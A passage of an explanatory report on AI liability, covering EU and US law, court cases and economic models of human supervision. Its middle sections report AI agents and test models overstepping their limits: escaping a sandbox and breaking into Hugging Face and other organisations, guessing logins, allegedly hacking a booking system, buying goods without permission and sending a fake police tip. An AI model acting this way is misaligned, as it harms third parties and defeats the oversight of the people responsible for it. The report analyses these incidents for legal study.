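The national laws will also differ a little, although the Directive aims for uniform rules. Eversheds Sutherland report that Finland and Sweden dropped the word "excessive" from the test for complex cases, which makes the test easier for victims to pass. Germany lets courts order disclosure from third parties as well as the defendant. A patient suing the company there could probably ask for the hospital's records too, though the court can't presume a defect just because a third party fails to cooperate.

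Britain is further behind. Its Law Commission, which advises the government on law reform, proposed on 8 October 2026 to count software and AI systems as products. According to Legal 500's *Your Software Is About To Become A "Product"* (2026), the final report is expected in late 2027, after which the government will decide whether to legislate.

### The AI Liability Directive

The European Commission proposed a second law, the AI Liability Directive, on 28 September 2022. It was meant for claims based on fault, which can be brought against deployers as well as manufacturers and can cover harms such as discrimination. It would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk AI systems suspected of causing harm.

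The proposal also included a "presumption of causality". A victim would still have had to prove that the defendant had broken a duty, such as a duty to monitor the system, and that the AI system's output (or its failure to produce one) had caused the harm. If the breach was reasonably likely to have influenced the output, the court would have presumed that it did, though the defendant could have tried to disprove this. The presumption would have helped victims establish the link between human carelessness and the system's behaviour without making anyone strictly liable.

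It would have done little for the patient with the missed tumour. The Commission explained in the preamble that the rules did not need to cover cases where an AI system only gave advice and a person made the decision, because victims can trace such harm to a human act as easily as if there had been no AI. That is true when the doctor was plainly careless, but it is less convincing when the tool misled a careful doctor, because the patient then has no careless human act to trace.

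The Commission announced the withdrawal in its 2025 work programme and made it official that October. Soares (2026) reports in *European Parliament Divided on How to Govern AI At Home and Abroad* that Commissioner Jozef Síkela later explained the withdrawal by saying national governments were very reluctant and no agreement was in sight. Support in Parliament was also weak. In May 2025, its internal market committee called the directive premature and unnecessary and recommended rejecting it.

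*The EU's Approach To AI Liability* (Micallef Grimaud, 2026) puts more weight on politics, linking the withdrawal to European doubts about over-regulation that followed the American turn towards deregulation. The two explanations are compatible, since the same doubts may have made governments reluctant to support the proposal, but it was in trouble before the Commission withdrew it.

### The dispute over reviving it

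On 22 October 2026, the parties that support Commission president Ursula von der Leyen split over whether to bring the rules back. *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes Alex Agius Saliba, a vice-president of the Socialists and Democrats, calling the withdrawal "a big mistake". The Dutch Green Kim van Sparrentak wanted a liability act that also covers the testing and development of AI. She said that when a phone charger explodes, nobody calls it innovative, and the manufacturer is liable.

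The centre-right Swedish member Arba Kokalari replied that the EU already has a full rulebook in the AI Act. She also argued that Europe must lead in developing AI to shape the world's rules, and that its developers are falling behind American and Chinese competitors. Henna Virkkunen, the technology commissioner, had made a similar point the week before. She repeatedly said that the AI Act was enough to deal with the risks from autonomous agents, according to Jahangir's *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (2026).

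Neither side has a very good main argument about compensation. The revised Product Liability Directive already applies to AI systems that injure someone, just as it applies to van Sparrentak's phone charger. The comparison doesn't help people who lose a job or a loan, because product liability doesn't cover those losses for any product. Kokalari's rulebook mostly sets out what companies must do before anyone is harmed. As the Socialist member Brando Benifei pointed out, its fines can punish a company without compensating the victims.

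The better argument for a new law is that some victims still have to prove fault and causation without help, particularly when nobody reviewed the AI system's decision and the harm was financial. The better argument against one is that the revised Product Liability Directive does not yet apply to any products, so nobody knows how much it will leave unresolved.

The split was also less clear than it appeared in the headlines. Axel Voss, the German conservative who had led Parliament's work on the old proposal, called in the debate for international inspections of AI with mandatory testing and liability requirements.

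### Blaming the machine or the user

Companies have also tried to avoid paying by arguing that the machine was responsible or that the user should have checked. Air Canada made both arguments before a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024).

After Jake Moffatt's grandmother died, Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved relatives. The chatbot answered that customers could claim the discount within 90 days of buying a ticket. But the airline didn't give the discount after travel, as a page linked from the chatbot's answer explained. Air Canada argued that Moffatt could have read that page, and that the airline was not liable for information from its agents or representatives, including a chatbot.

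The tribunal called the second argument "a remarkable submission". It held that the chatbot was part of the airline's website, and that customers had no reason to know that one part of the site was accurate and another wasn't. It found the airline negligent for failing to take reasonable care to ensure the chatbot was accurate, and awarded C$650.88 in damages, plus interest and fees. The sum was small and the decision doesn't bind other courts, but the tribunal reached it by applying existing law.

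Google's argument in Munich was more sophisticated. German law had long protected search engines because the internet would be unusable without them and they can't check every page they link to. A search engine was therefore liable only after someone told it about an obvious violation. The court refused to extend this protection to Google's AI summaries, reasoning that people can use the internet well without them and that Google can check them against the pages they draw on (LG München I, 2026).

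Google's AI had confused the publishers with other, disreputable companies, and none of the linked sources connected the two. The court noted that if Google weren't liable, the publishers might have nobody to sue, because the websites had never made the false claims.

Google also argued that users know not to trust AI blindly and can follow the links. The judges accepted that users can check, but held that being able to disprove a statement doesn't excuse whoever made it. They compared the summaries to newspaper front pages, where the publisher is liable for a statement that makes sense on its own even though readers could learn more by opening the paper. They added that the summaries would be much less useful if everybody had to check every link. The Decoder's *Landmark German ruling declares Google's AI Overviews are Google's own words* (2026) describes an analysis by the startup Oumi,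 which suggests that checking the links often wouldn't work. The summaries were right 91% of the time, but the linked pages did not support 56% of the correct answers.

The ruling is narrower than it appears in some reports. The publishers asked for an injunction, so Google paid them no compensation but faces fines if it repeats the claims. The court left open whether Google might have to check a summary only after a complaint, because the publishers had already complained by email and through Google's own form. The ruling isn't final, as Google has said it will appeal, according to Tech Times' *Google Will Appeal a German Ruling That Makes It Legally Liable* (2026).

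Courts in Frankfurt, Hamburg and Hamm have accepted similar liability under different German laws, and Vetrugno concludes from this pattern that companies must now answer for whatever their generative AI tells the public. That conclusion is premature while an appeal from the Hamm case can still go to Germany's Federal Court of Justice, but so far the argument that users should have checked the AI's answers has not persuaded the judges.

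Under the California statute AB 316, in force since 1 January 2026, a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system can't argue that the AI caused the harm autonomously. If the patient with the missed tumour sued in California, this would apply to the doctor, the hospital and the company.

But the law only removes a defence, so the patient would still have to prove negligence or a defect. Each defendant could still argue that it was careful, that it could not have foreseen the harm, or that somebody else was at fault. Air Canada lost without such a law, so AB 316 may change few verdicts. Its main effect may be to stop companies from raising the argument.

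### Self-driving cars in Britain

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 moves responsibility for how a car drives from the driver to a company, called the authorised self-driving entity, once the government authorises the car as self-driving. Regulators can fine the company or suspend the authorisation. The person who would otherwise be the driver becomes a "user-in-charge", and prosecutors can't charge them with dangerous or careless driving while the car is driving itself. They still have to keep the car insured and take over when the car asks, after a set warning period.

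The Act does this by relieving the person in the car of supervision. A car counts as driving itself only if nobody has to monitor it or the road in case they need to intervene immediately. So the Act would not have protected Rafaela Vasquez or George McGee, who were both supposed to watch the road. The Act also makes it an offence to market a car in a way likely to confuse people about whether it can drive itself, which is roughly what the plaintiffs in Miami accused Tesla of doing.

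Under the earlier Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, the insurer of a self-driving car must compensate the victims of an accident the car causes while driving itself. Victims don't have to prove a defect or anyone's carelessness, though their own carelessness can reduce the payment. In 2025 the government said it aimed to bring the whole 2024 Act into force in the second half of 2027.

The insurer can then try to recover the money from the manufacturer or anyone else who is liable. It still has to prove its case, but it has far more time, money and technical help to do so than an injured pedestrian does.

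## Who answers when an AI agent acts without approval?

Someone harmed by an AI agent may not know that an agent was involved, whereas someone hit by a self-driving car can usually find out whose car it was. It is also hard to keep a person in the loop with agents, because one instruction can lead to thousands of actions and nobody has time to approve each of them.

Sometimes the person harmed is the user. *The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net* (Haykel, 2025) describes how OpenAI's agent Operator spent $31.43 of a journalist's money on eggs, although OpenAI had designed it to ask permission before buying anything. The journalist had at least chosen to use Operator and knew which company to complain to.

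An AI agent can harm people who never chose to use it. Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026) reports that an Australian man asked his agent to get him into a sold-out fitness class, and that the agent allegedly hacked the booking system and removed another customer. That customer had no contract with the man or with the company behind the agent. Asking the man to approve the booking would not have protected the other customer unless the man could see how the agent had got the place.

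Chris Painter, president of METR, a nonprofit that works with AI companies to study their models, told a Senate hearing that agents do so much so quickly that detailed human supervision is often impossible, and that companies rely on AI systems to monitor other AI systems (Krishnan, 2026, *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After 'Rogue AI' Incident*). A person in such a company may still be on the loop, but mostly by reading one AI system's reports about another.

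Medsker and Virmani (2026), in *The accountability vacuum*, argue that no single person controls every step leading to the harm. They also object to calling agents "autonomous", because the word makes a failure sound as if nobody caused it, even though people chose the agent's goals, its permissions and where to use it.

### The 2026 test incidents

In July 2026 OpenAI tested the hacking skills of several of its models, with safeguards reduced for the test, in a sandbox meant to keep them off the internet. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) acknowledges that the models got around the controls, reached the internet and broke into parts of OpenAI's research systems and those of Hugging Face, a platform where developers store and share AI models and code. OpenAI attributed the incident mainly to an unreleased research model.

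*AI Gone Rogue*, a law firm's briefing (Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish, 2026), reports that Hugging Face counted about 17,000 actions in under two days, taken with little or no human direction. That is roughly one action every ten seconds. A reviewer who spent 90 seconds on each would have needed 53 eight-hour days.

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to check its own records. It reviewed more than 141,000 test runs, according to PBS's *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing* (2026). Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reported that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the real systems of three organisations, two of which had not noticed the intrusions. Anthropic blamed a setup mistake that left some tests connected to the internet, although the models had been told they had no access.

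Google followed on 18 September. Soares (2026) reports in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* that a Gemini model got into three companies' systems during a cybersecurity test, after finding information online and guessing login details that it treated as part of the exercise.

The known damage at Hugging Face was limited, according to Scientific American. Its chief executive, Clément Delangue, praised OpenAI's help with the investigation in Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026), and said the company would not sue, according to eNCA's *When rogue AI launches a cyberattack, who is legally responsible?*

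### Who could Hugging Face have sued?

Suppose the models had wiped out months of Hugging Face's work. Disputes over AI usually involve a provider, a deployer and a user who can blame one another, but here OpenAI built and ran the models, and its own staff set the task. Hugging Face would easily have known whom to sue, but would have had much more trouble deciding on what grounds.

Product liability fits poorly because OpenAI had not sold or released the main model involved. Under the EU's revised Product Liability Directive, a manufacturer can argue that a product left its control against its will. Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher whom Soares interviewed, asks whether it should be enough for an AI company to say it didn't want this to happen, or whether someone should examine what it did to prevent it. The Directive would not help Hugging Face, since only individual people can claim under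 it.

A negligence claim looks more promising. Lawfare explains that companies owe a duty of care to everyone their activities foreseeably put at risk, so a stranger can sue without a contract. But the duty mainly covers physical injury and property damage. Much of the cost of a break-in is staff time and lost business, which courts are more reluctant to compensate in negligence.

Hugging Face would also have had to show that OpenAI was careless. Joshua Saxe, a security specialist who used to work at Meta, told Scientific American that OpenAI's test was "totally normal" and that the industry had run such tests for years. Evidence of common practice would help OpenAI in court, though a common practice can still be careless. Saxe said the difference this time was that the models had become more capable. A company whose model escapes a test in 2027 will find it harder to argue that it could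 not have foreseen the danger.

The main American hacking law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, lets victims sue and prosecutors bring charges. No court has decided how to judge intent under it when an AI system breaks in. Cohen and colleagues think the provision against intentionally accessing a computer without authorisation and recklessly causing damage might apply. They argue that it could be reckless to set a highly capable model to exploit software weaknesses with its safeguards off and a connection to the outside. They cite the conviction of Robert Morris, whose self-copying program spread through university, government and military computers without further direction from him.

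The comparison is imperfect because that provision requires intentional access, even though recklessness is enough for the damage. Morris meant his program to enter other people's computers, whereas OpenAI had put its models in a sandbox to keep them from doing so. To apply the provision to OpenAI, a court would have to find that a company can intend a break-in it tried to prevent, or attribute the model's apparent purpose to the company.

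British law may have a similar gap. According to the law firm Mishcon de Reya, it is unclear whether or when Britain's 1990 computer misuse law covers someone who negligently or recklessly releases a system that then hacks others.

### The agent as an employee

Gabriel Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston quoted by eNCA, says OpenAI would be liable if a human employee had broken into Hugging Face, but the law treats an AI agent very differently. One solution, proposed by Schneier and Sanders, is to treat an AI agent as its deployer's agent in the legal sense. The victim would then not have to show that anyone at the company was careless.

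Employers do not answer for everything their staff do, though. An English judge ruled in 1834 that a master is not liable for a servant who goes off "on a frolic of his own". A defence lawyer could argue that OpenAI's models were on such a frolic, since OpenAI described their actions as misaligned with the goals of their tasks. But Dickinson Wright's *It Wasn't Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026) quotes OpenAI attributing the incident to models "resorting to misaligned strategies to solve hard tasks", which sounds more like an employee breaking the rules to get the job done. Employers are often liable for that.

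The proposal is harder on deployers that did not build the agent. A shop that buys an agent to order its stock would have to pay for flaws it could not see or repair. It might hope to recover the money from the provider, but Dickinson Wright reports that one of the biggest providers has updated its commercial terms to make business customers "solely responsible" for the AI's mistakes. Such terms affect only which of the two companies bears the loss, and a third party who never agreed to them can still sue the provider.

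Human agents also owe loyalty to the people they act for. Senator Mark Warner's draft AI AGENT Act would extend this duty to AI agents that act for consumers, so that Amazon's assistant, for example, would have to serve the shopper's interests rather than Amazon's. *Senator Warner Makes a First Foray into Agentic AI Regulation* (Goodman, 2026) notes that the conditions for this to work are not yet in place. The duty also would not protect third parties, because an agent can harm them while being loyal to its user, as the agent that hacked the fitness class arguably was.

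### Strict liability for the provider

A writer in Tech Policy Press proposes treating advanced AI as an ultrahazardous activity. American courts apply strict liability to such activities, which, like blasting with explosives, remain dangerous however carefully people do them. The proposal suits the test incidents well because OpenAI chose to run a risky test for its own purposes, and Hugging Face, which had no say in it, bore part of the risk.

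It also addresses accidents that happen even when companies are careful. Haykel argues that agents may cause harm even when nobody was grossly negligent in designing them, as in the egg example.

Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, told Axios that courts are unlikely to impose strict liability on AI makers under current law if they see AI as socially useful. The same model might be used to plan a holiday or to probe a bank's defences, and only the second use closely resembles blasting, a standard example of an activity subject to strict liability. A court could limit strict liability to dangerous uses, such as hacking tests, but it would then have to decide which uses count as dangerous.

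Providers may also have little control over what others do with their models. Axios gives the example of a business that builds an agent on an open-source model, hosts it with a cloud company and harms a third company. The model's developer may have earned nothing from this and had no way to switch the agent off. Anat Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, thinks leading AI companies are often best placed to bear primary responsibility, but that companies that host or deploy a model may deserve a share when their choices contribute to the harm.

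Some scholars think strict liability is necessary because nobody can prove fault inside an opaque system. *Liability for AI Agents* (Herbosch, 2025) describes the widespread belief that AI's opacity and unpredictability make existing liability law inadequate. Lior argues that courts don't always need to see inside the system. If a self-driving car runs a red light, a judge can infer fault from that alone. The inference is harder with agents, since an unusual action on a website is less obviously wrong.

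Strict liability also doesn't help victims who can't tell whose agent harmed them. Two of the organisations in Anthropic's tests did not know anyone had broken in. In May 2026 an attack involving hundreds of software packages forced the registry RubyGems to pause new sign-ups. According to Dickinson Wright, independent researchers only later traced the attack to OpenAI's agents. Haykel discusses a no-fault compensation scheme, which could pay victims without working out who was to blame. It could even pay when nobody identifies the agent, provided AI companies or taxpayers fund it in advance. But a company has less reason to be careful if it pays the same contribution whatever its agents do.

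### Named people

Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority published a voluntary framework for agentic AI in January 2026. It asks organisations to make people answerable for their agents and to decide in advance which actions need a person's approval. This suits agents better than requiring a person to approve every action, because an organisation can reserve approval for actions that are costly or hard to reverse.

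Whether naming a responsible person works depends on who is named. If an organisation names the employee who happened to be watching the agent, it may just have chosen its moral crumple zone in advance. No employee could have followed 17,000 actions, but whoever decided to reduce the models' safeguards while a link to the outside remained had as much time to think as they wanted. Cohen and colleagues advise companies to record each such decision, including the risk assessment and who approved it. They recommend this partly as a defence, since a careful record makes recklessness harder to prove. A company could therefore keep excellent records mainly to avoid paying damages.

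Naming a person also doesn't compensate anyone, because few employees could pay for serious damage to another company. The framework doesn't settle who would pay. In May 2026, the same authority published a discussion paper on legal responsibility for AI agents, according to Solicitors Journal. Naming people could be combined with either of the other proposals, so that the company pays and a named person has to explain what happened.

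### The American preference for lawsuits

In autumn 2026 the White House preferred lawsuits under existing law over new rules. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told a House committee in September that the best guarantee of safety is that "the creators are liable for what they build and generate", according to FedScoop's *Treasury's Scott Bessent says no liability exemptions for AI labs*. He said AI companies were asking for an exemption from liability and urged Congress to refuse.

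This was only partly accurate. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had asked for a narrow waiver so that companies could discuss safety with one another, which concerns competition law rather than compensation for victims. But OpenAI had previously backed an Illinois bill that would limit liability for harm from AI. JawaPos' *Trump Tak Beri Perlindungan Hukum Pengembang AI* (2026) reports that Bessent also told CNBC that OpenAI's management, not a group of agents, was responsible for the Hugging Face incident.

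On 9 October the administration's new AI task force warned companies to disclose incidents immediately and remedy any harm, according to *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* (Eastland, 2026). Anthropic had just disclosed that its models had sent a fake tip to police during testing. The task force did not say what would happen to companies that failed to comply.

Lawyers doubt that existing law can do what the White House wants. Ben Hayum of the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, told Eastland that it remains unsettled whether AI companies are legally responsible for securing their models, or whether users share responsibility for their instructions. *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports Weil's fear that an agent might do something a person would be prosecuted for, and that existing law would hold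 nobody responsible. A negligence claim might still succeed in such a case, but a policy that relies on lawsuits also needs someone who wants to sue, and Hugging Face did not want to.

Kevin Frazier, a legal scholar at the University of Texas, objects to relying on the courts for a different reason. He thinks it is too early because the industry has not settled its norms, so judges have little to measure a company's conduct against. *The Case for AI Liability* (Weil, 2025) argues the opposite. Frazier and Weil were debating a proposal to stop states from regulating AI for ten years.

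Several bills in Congress would change the law. One of them, the AI Agent Accountability Act, which Republican senator Josh Hawley and Democratic senator Chris Murphy announced on 1 October, would extend the hacking law. Developers would face criminal and civil liability if they knew, or had reason to know, that an agent could hack and failed to put reasonable safeguards in place. According to MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking*, the bill would also cover operators who knowingly run an agent that "recklessly" causes damage. Courts would have to decide what makes software reckless. Murphy said heads of AI companies could go to prison.

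The CLAIM Act, a draft bill from Democratic representative Lori Trahan, would make it easier for third parties to sue developers, according to *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026). Developers would be responsible for harm even if they had taken reasonable care.

The two proposals would have treated the Hugging Face case differently. Under the Hawley–Murphy bill, a victim could easily show that OpenAI knew its models might hack, because it was testing whether they could. The dispute would be over whether the sandbox was a reasonable safeguard, a question that would not matter under Trahan's draft.

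Other proposals are broader. The AI LEAD Act would apply product liability to AI systems and let victims, state attorneys general and the federal attorney general sue, according to a summary from the Senate Judiciary Committee. According to Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes To AI Liability* (2026), a draft by the Republican senator Marsha Blackburn would let people claim for financial loss and damage to their reputation, and would stop companies from unreasonably limiting their liability by contract. But a bill that covers only products may not apply to a company whose model was still in testing.

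These bills go further than the administration seems to want. According to The Fulcrum, a federal framework from earlier in 2026 urged Congress to avoid open-ended liability and not to hold developers responsible when third parties misuse their tools. Hawley told the Senate hearing that an AI agent is a product like any other, and that anyone who makes one recklessly should pay for the damage.

### Is the EU's AI Act enough?

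The European Commission also thinks its existing law is sufficient, though it is referring to regulation rather than lawsuits. Its spokesman Thomas Regnier called the EU's rules "fully fit for purpose", according to The New Indian Express. Under the AI Act, providers of the most advanced models have to assess and reduce serious risks, including loss of control. The Commission told Soares that these duties apply from the start of a model's main training until its retirement.

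Four members of the European Parliament, including Brando Benifei, who led the negotiations on the Act, replied that its rules do not apply to research, testing or development. They also argued that Europeans are unprotected because the Commission dropped the AI Liability Directive. Regnier answered that the EU can enforce the Act from the testing phase onwards if a provider loses control of a model in a way that affects the EU's internal market.

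Both sides can cite the Act, which excludes research, testing and development before a system or model goes on the market, but not testing in real-world conditions. OpenAI planned its test for a sandbox, but the models then acted in the real world, which the lawmakers who wrote the exclusion probably did not have in mind. Gori told Soares that experts have no clear consensus on how the EU's AI Office can use its powers over models still in testing. Since August 2026 the Office has been able to ask a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, but these remedies do little about a model that nobody outside the company can use.

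The four members have the stronger case on compensation. If the Commission is right about testing, it can fine a company whose model breaks into a European business, but the business gets none of the fine. Even the withdrawn directive would have helped the business only if the company had been at fault.

Enforcement has been slow to start. Soares says the Commission has admitted that OpenAI did not file a report the Act required on the RubyGems incident. The AI Office has about 125 staff, which Benifei says is nowhere near enough. An anonymous EU official told The New Indian Express that the bloc might hesitate to use its full powers against American companies because Europe depends on their technology.

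## Does liability make supervision more careful?

Hugging Face never sued OpenAI, but the chance of a lawsuit can change what a company does before anything goes wrong. The argument for liability relies on this effect, which economists call deterrence. Economic theory mostly supports this part of the argument, but it also predicts that a liable company will sometimes supervise very little. The evidence comes mainly from a small trial with physicians and a count of court filings with invented citations, and both are hard to interpret.

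### How the threat of paying is supposed to work

A company that must pay for the harm it causes will spend money on prevention as long as each extra dollar saves it more than a dollar in expected damages. Expected damages are the size of the harm multiplied by its probability. Lawfare gives this as the rationale for American product liability.

Judges sometimes use the same reasoning to decide whether someone was negligent. In 1947 the American judge Learned Hand ruled on a barge that broke loose in New York harbour and sank while the man employed to look after it was ashore. Hand wrote that an owner is careless to skip a precaution that would cost less than the harm multiplied by its probability, a test now called the Hand formula.

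Suppose, with invented numbers, that an AI system gets 1% of its outputs wrong and each error costs somebody $50,000, so the expected harm is $500 per output. The deployer can pay someone $1 to glance at each output, which catches 30% of the errors, or $20 to check it carefully, which catches 80%.

| | Cost of checking | Expected harm that remains | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No check | $0 | $500 | $500 |
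| Glance | $1 | $350 | $351 |
| Careful check | $20 | $100 | $120 |

The careful check costs $19 more than the glance and prevents another $250 of harm. A deployer that pays for none of the harm has no financial reason to check. It will prefer the careful check to the glance only if it bears more than 7.6% of the harm ($19 divided by $250). Paying for part of the harm can therefore be enough to deter carelessness, but deterrence can fail if most victims never claim. If one victim in 20 wins compensation, the deployer bears 5% of the harm and chooses the glance.

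As the AI improves, even a deployer that bears all the harm will stop checking carefully once the error rate falls below 0.076%, or about one output in 1,300. At an error rate of 0.05%, the glance costs $18.50 in total and the careful check costs $25. By this reasoning the deployer is right to switch to glancing, because the extra checking costs more than the harm it prevents. The threshold depends heavily on how much harm an error can do. If each error cost $5 million, careful checking would be worthwhile until errors fell to about one in 130,000.

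The economist Steven Shavell showed in 1980 that negligence and strict liability can lead to the same amount of care but different amounts of activity. Suppose a careful check costs a deployer $20 per output, and the errors it misses cause $100 of harm per output. The deployer pays $20 under negligence and $120 under strict liability, and in this example the careful check is its cheapest option under both rules. If using the AI system saves the deployer $60 per output in other costs, it would use the system under negligence, gaining $40 per output while its victims lose $100. Under strict liability it wouldn't use the system.

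Negligence also requires a court to find out how carefully the supervisor checked. The records may show the same approval after a glance as after a careful check. Under strict liability, the court doesn't need to know how careful the supervisor was.

### Should the user or the maker pay?

In this example, the deployer can check for errors, but only the provider can make the AI system more accurate, so a liability rule has to motivate both.

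*Mitigating Generative AI Hallucinations* (De Chiara, Manna and Singh, 2026) models an expert, such as a surgeon, who chooses between a safe treatment and a risky one. The risky one is better for the expert but may seriously harm the patient. An AI system recommends one of the two, and when it hallucinates, its recommendation is no better than a coin toss. The expert can pay to check the recommendation, which exposes some hallucinations. The system's maker can spend money on accuracy, but the expert can't see how much.

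If the expert is liable, she checks exactly when checking is worthwhile for society, because she bears all the gains and losses from the decision. But the company spends nothing on accuracy, because it pays no damages and can't charge extra for an improvement that buyers can't see. If the company is liable, it invests in accuracy, though less than is ideal, and the expert usually has less reason to check because the company will pay for a wrong recommendation.

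De Chiara and colleagues conclude that the expert should be liable only when it is essential that she check. Once the basic technology is accurate enough without checking, making the company liable is better. So the best rule may change as AI improves.

In this model, good supervision also reduces the company's incentive to improve its product. Suppose the risky treatment would harm one patient in five, at a cost of $50,000, and the company is liable. If surgeons never check, each percentage point of accuracy saves the company $50 in expected damages per use. If surgeons catch 80% of the hallucinations, it saves only $10, because most errors no longer hurt anyone. Better technology can also lead experts to stop checking while checking is still worthwhile.

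More checking isn't always a good sign. A surgeon who would have to pay for a disaster might refuse to operate on the advice of a mediocre tool. A surgeon protected from liability might consider operating, and check the advice for the sake of her reputation. She checks more than the first surgeon, but only because she is considering an operation that she would have ruled out if she were liable.

A compromise is to make the expert liable unless she checked, in which case the company pays. In the model, this rule leaves little reason to prefer full liability for the expert, except where her reputation hardly affects her choices. But courts would have to verify that she checked, which the dispute over nH Predict suggests can be hard.

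The model assumes that experts judge the AI's accuracy correctly on average and check equally well at the start and end of the day. It also assumes that the same person decides, checks and pays for mistakes, which may be true of a surgeon in private practice but not of a clerk in a bank.

### Users who trust too much or stop watching

*Advisory algorithms and liability rules* (Obidzinski and Oytana, 2022) assumes instead that users overrate the AI. If users judged its accuracy correctly, making them liable would be enough to give the manufacturer a reason to improve it, because they would pay more for a more accurate system to avoid damages. When users overrate the system, the manufacturer can sell them a mediocre one at the price of a good one.

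This differs from De Chiara and colleagues' result because of what buyers know. If buyers can tell how accurate a system is, the price they will pay can reward the company for accuracy. If they can't, or if they overestimate its accuracy, the company needs to bear some liability itself.

In this model, users stop using their own judgement if the manufacturer bears all the liability. For example, an algorithm might predict whether a patient has cancer, and the doctor then has to work out whether intensive treatment would help this patient. That is not quite the same as catching the algorithm's errors. Obidzinski and Oytana recommend giving users enough of the liability that they make this effort, while leaving the manufacturer with as much reason as possible to improve quality.

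In the invented example above, if the deployer bears 10% of the harm and the provider 90%, the deployer still chooses the careful check, which costs it $30 per output against $36 for the glance. The provider faces $90 of expected damages per output, so it has a good reason to reduce errors. But the deployer now stops checking carefully when the error rate falls below 0.76%, rather than the 0.076% that applies when it bears all the harm. Lawmakers might therefore have to change the shares as the system improved.

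Obidzinski and Oytana also find that a negligence rule for the manufacturer, with a minimum quality standard, generally gives the best result. This rule requires a court or regulator that can judge how good an algorithm ought to be.

*Artificial intelligence, inattention and liability rules* (Obidzinski and Oytana, 2024) models semi-autonomous systems, such as cars that sometimes ask the driver to take over. In the model, users become less attentive as the system does more by itself. In one example, a person working without the system causes an expected harm of 10. A system with low autonomy needs the user 60% of the time, and each intervention causes an expected harm of 20, so the total is 12. A highly autonomous system needs the user only 20% of the time, so although each intervention causes an expected harm of 30, the total falls to 6. A partly automated system can therefore be more dangerous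 than no automation and still be worthwhile because it saves the user effort.

The highly autonomous system is the best of the three for society. If users bear all the harm, however, the manufacturer earns more by selling the less autonomous one, 11 instead of 7. If the manufacturer bears all the harm, it earns 1 by selling the highly autonomous system and loses 1 by selling the less autonomous one. But it can then raise its profit to 2 by charging a higher price that only three-quarters of users will pay. The other quarter underestimate the harm that their own inattention causes, so they undervalue the system.

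In an extension of the model, users can make an effort to stay attentive. Users who know that their attention wanders try harder when they bear more of the liability, but the result doesn't cover users who don't know this about themselves. That is a serious gap if real supervisors resemble the clinicians interviewed after the knee-scan study, who all denied that the AI had misled them.

### How much to leave to the machine

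Companies also decide how much of a task a person will control. Chen and Hua study this choice for products such as self-driving cars in *Product Safety in the Age of AI*. An AI system may cause ordinary accidents, but it may also cause harm so large that making the company pay for all of it is impractical. The company then has too little reason to keep a person in control.

Chen and Hua propose making the company pay more than the actual harm in ordinary accidents. To see why this might work, suppose a car company could earn $100 per car by removing the driver's controls, but removing them would cause $60 of expected harm in ordinary accidents and $70 in rare disasters, of which the company could pay only $10. The company would remove the controls because it would gain $100 and pay $70, although the total harm is $130. If courts doubled the damages for ordinary accidents, the company would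 pay $130 for removing the controls, so it would keep them.

The higher damages can be worthwhile even if they discourage some research. But liability works less well when the company must decide how much to spend on research aimed specifically at preventing disasters. Chen and Hua find that regulation limiting the extreme risk can work better in that case.

### Promising to pay as proof of supervision

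A contract can also create liability. Andreas Bauer's *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* considers firms that sell expert work done largely by AI and promise that competent people stand behind it. Clients can't see whether these people exist or could fix a mistake. A firm can make its promise believable by agreeing to pay a penalty if the work fails, since a firm without capable reviewers would have to pay too often.

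The penalty has to exceed the client's loss, because clients can't always prove that the work failed. If a failure costs the client $100,000 and the client can prove it 85% of the time, the firm has to promise about $118,000 to make up for the cases the client can't prove. If the firm checks the work with a tool built on the same AI model that produced it, the tool may repeat the model's mistakes and make failures harder to prove. If the client could prove only half of the failures, the penalty would have to be $200,000.

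Since a UK Supreme Court ruling in 2015, English courts have struck down a penalty only if it is out of all proportion to a legitimate interest of the party it protects. Bauer asks whether keeping capable human reviewers could count as such an interest. In the model, courts recognise the interest only if these penalties help clients identify firms with real reviewers, which the penalties can do only if people expect courts to enforce them.

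In Bauer's numbers for England, courts end up enforcing penalties of either four times the loss or no more than the loss itself. If people expect courts to enforce less than 1.77 times the loss, their expectations gradually fall to compensation for the loss alone. Firms then cannot prove that their supervision is real and have no reason to pay for it, so supervision suffers in this model when the ceiling on penalties is too low. In the United States, where courts generally refuse to enforce penalties above a reasonable estimate of the loss, the model predicts that promises to pay larger penalties cannot work.

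Bauer had found no court that recognised this interest, and took the model's numbers from legal sources instead of estimating them from data. The model also covers only clients who sign contracts, though a rejected job applicant might still benefit if the employer's contract led to better supervision.

### A trial with physicians

Few experiments have tested whether people supervise AI better when they are responsible for its mistakes. In *Impact of Responsibility Allocation Structures on Diagnostic Quality in AI-Assisted Diagnosis*, Liu and Wu recruited 105 licensed physicians on a Chinese online platform and randomly assigned them to four groups. They excluded nine who failed attention checks, leaving 24 per group for analysis.

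Each physician diagnosed ten written cases adapted from China's medical licensing exam. They gave an initial diagnosis, saw advice from ChatGPT and could then change their answer if ChatGPT disagreed. The first group was told nothing about responsibility. The second was told that they were fully responsible for the diagnosis, and the third that they shared responsibility equally with the AI's developers. The fourth received reminders about responsibility when they disagreed with the AI.

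| Group | Correct final diagnoses | Gap between confidence and correctness (0 is best) |
|---|---|---|
| No statement | 59.2% | 0.15 |
| Full responsibility | 59.6% | 0.19 |
| Equal responsibility | 49.6% | 0.38 |
| Reminder at disagreement | 71.7% | 0.04 |

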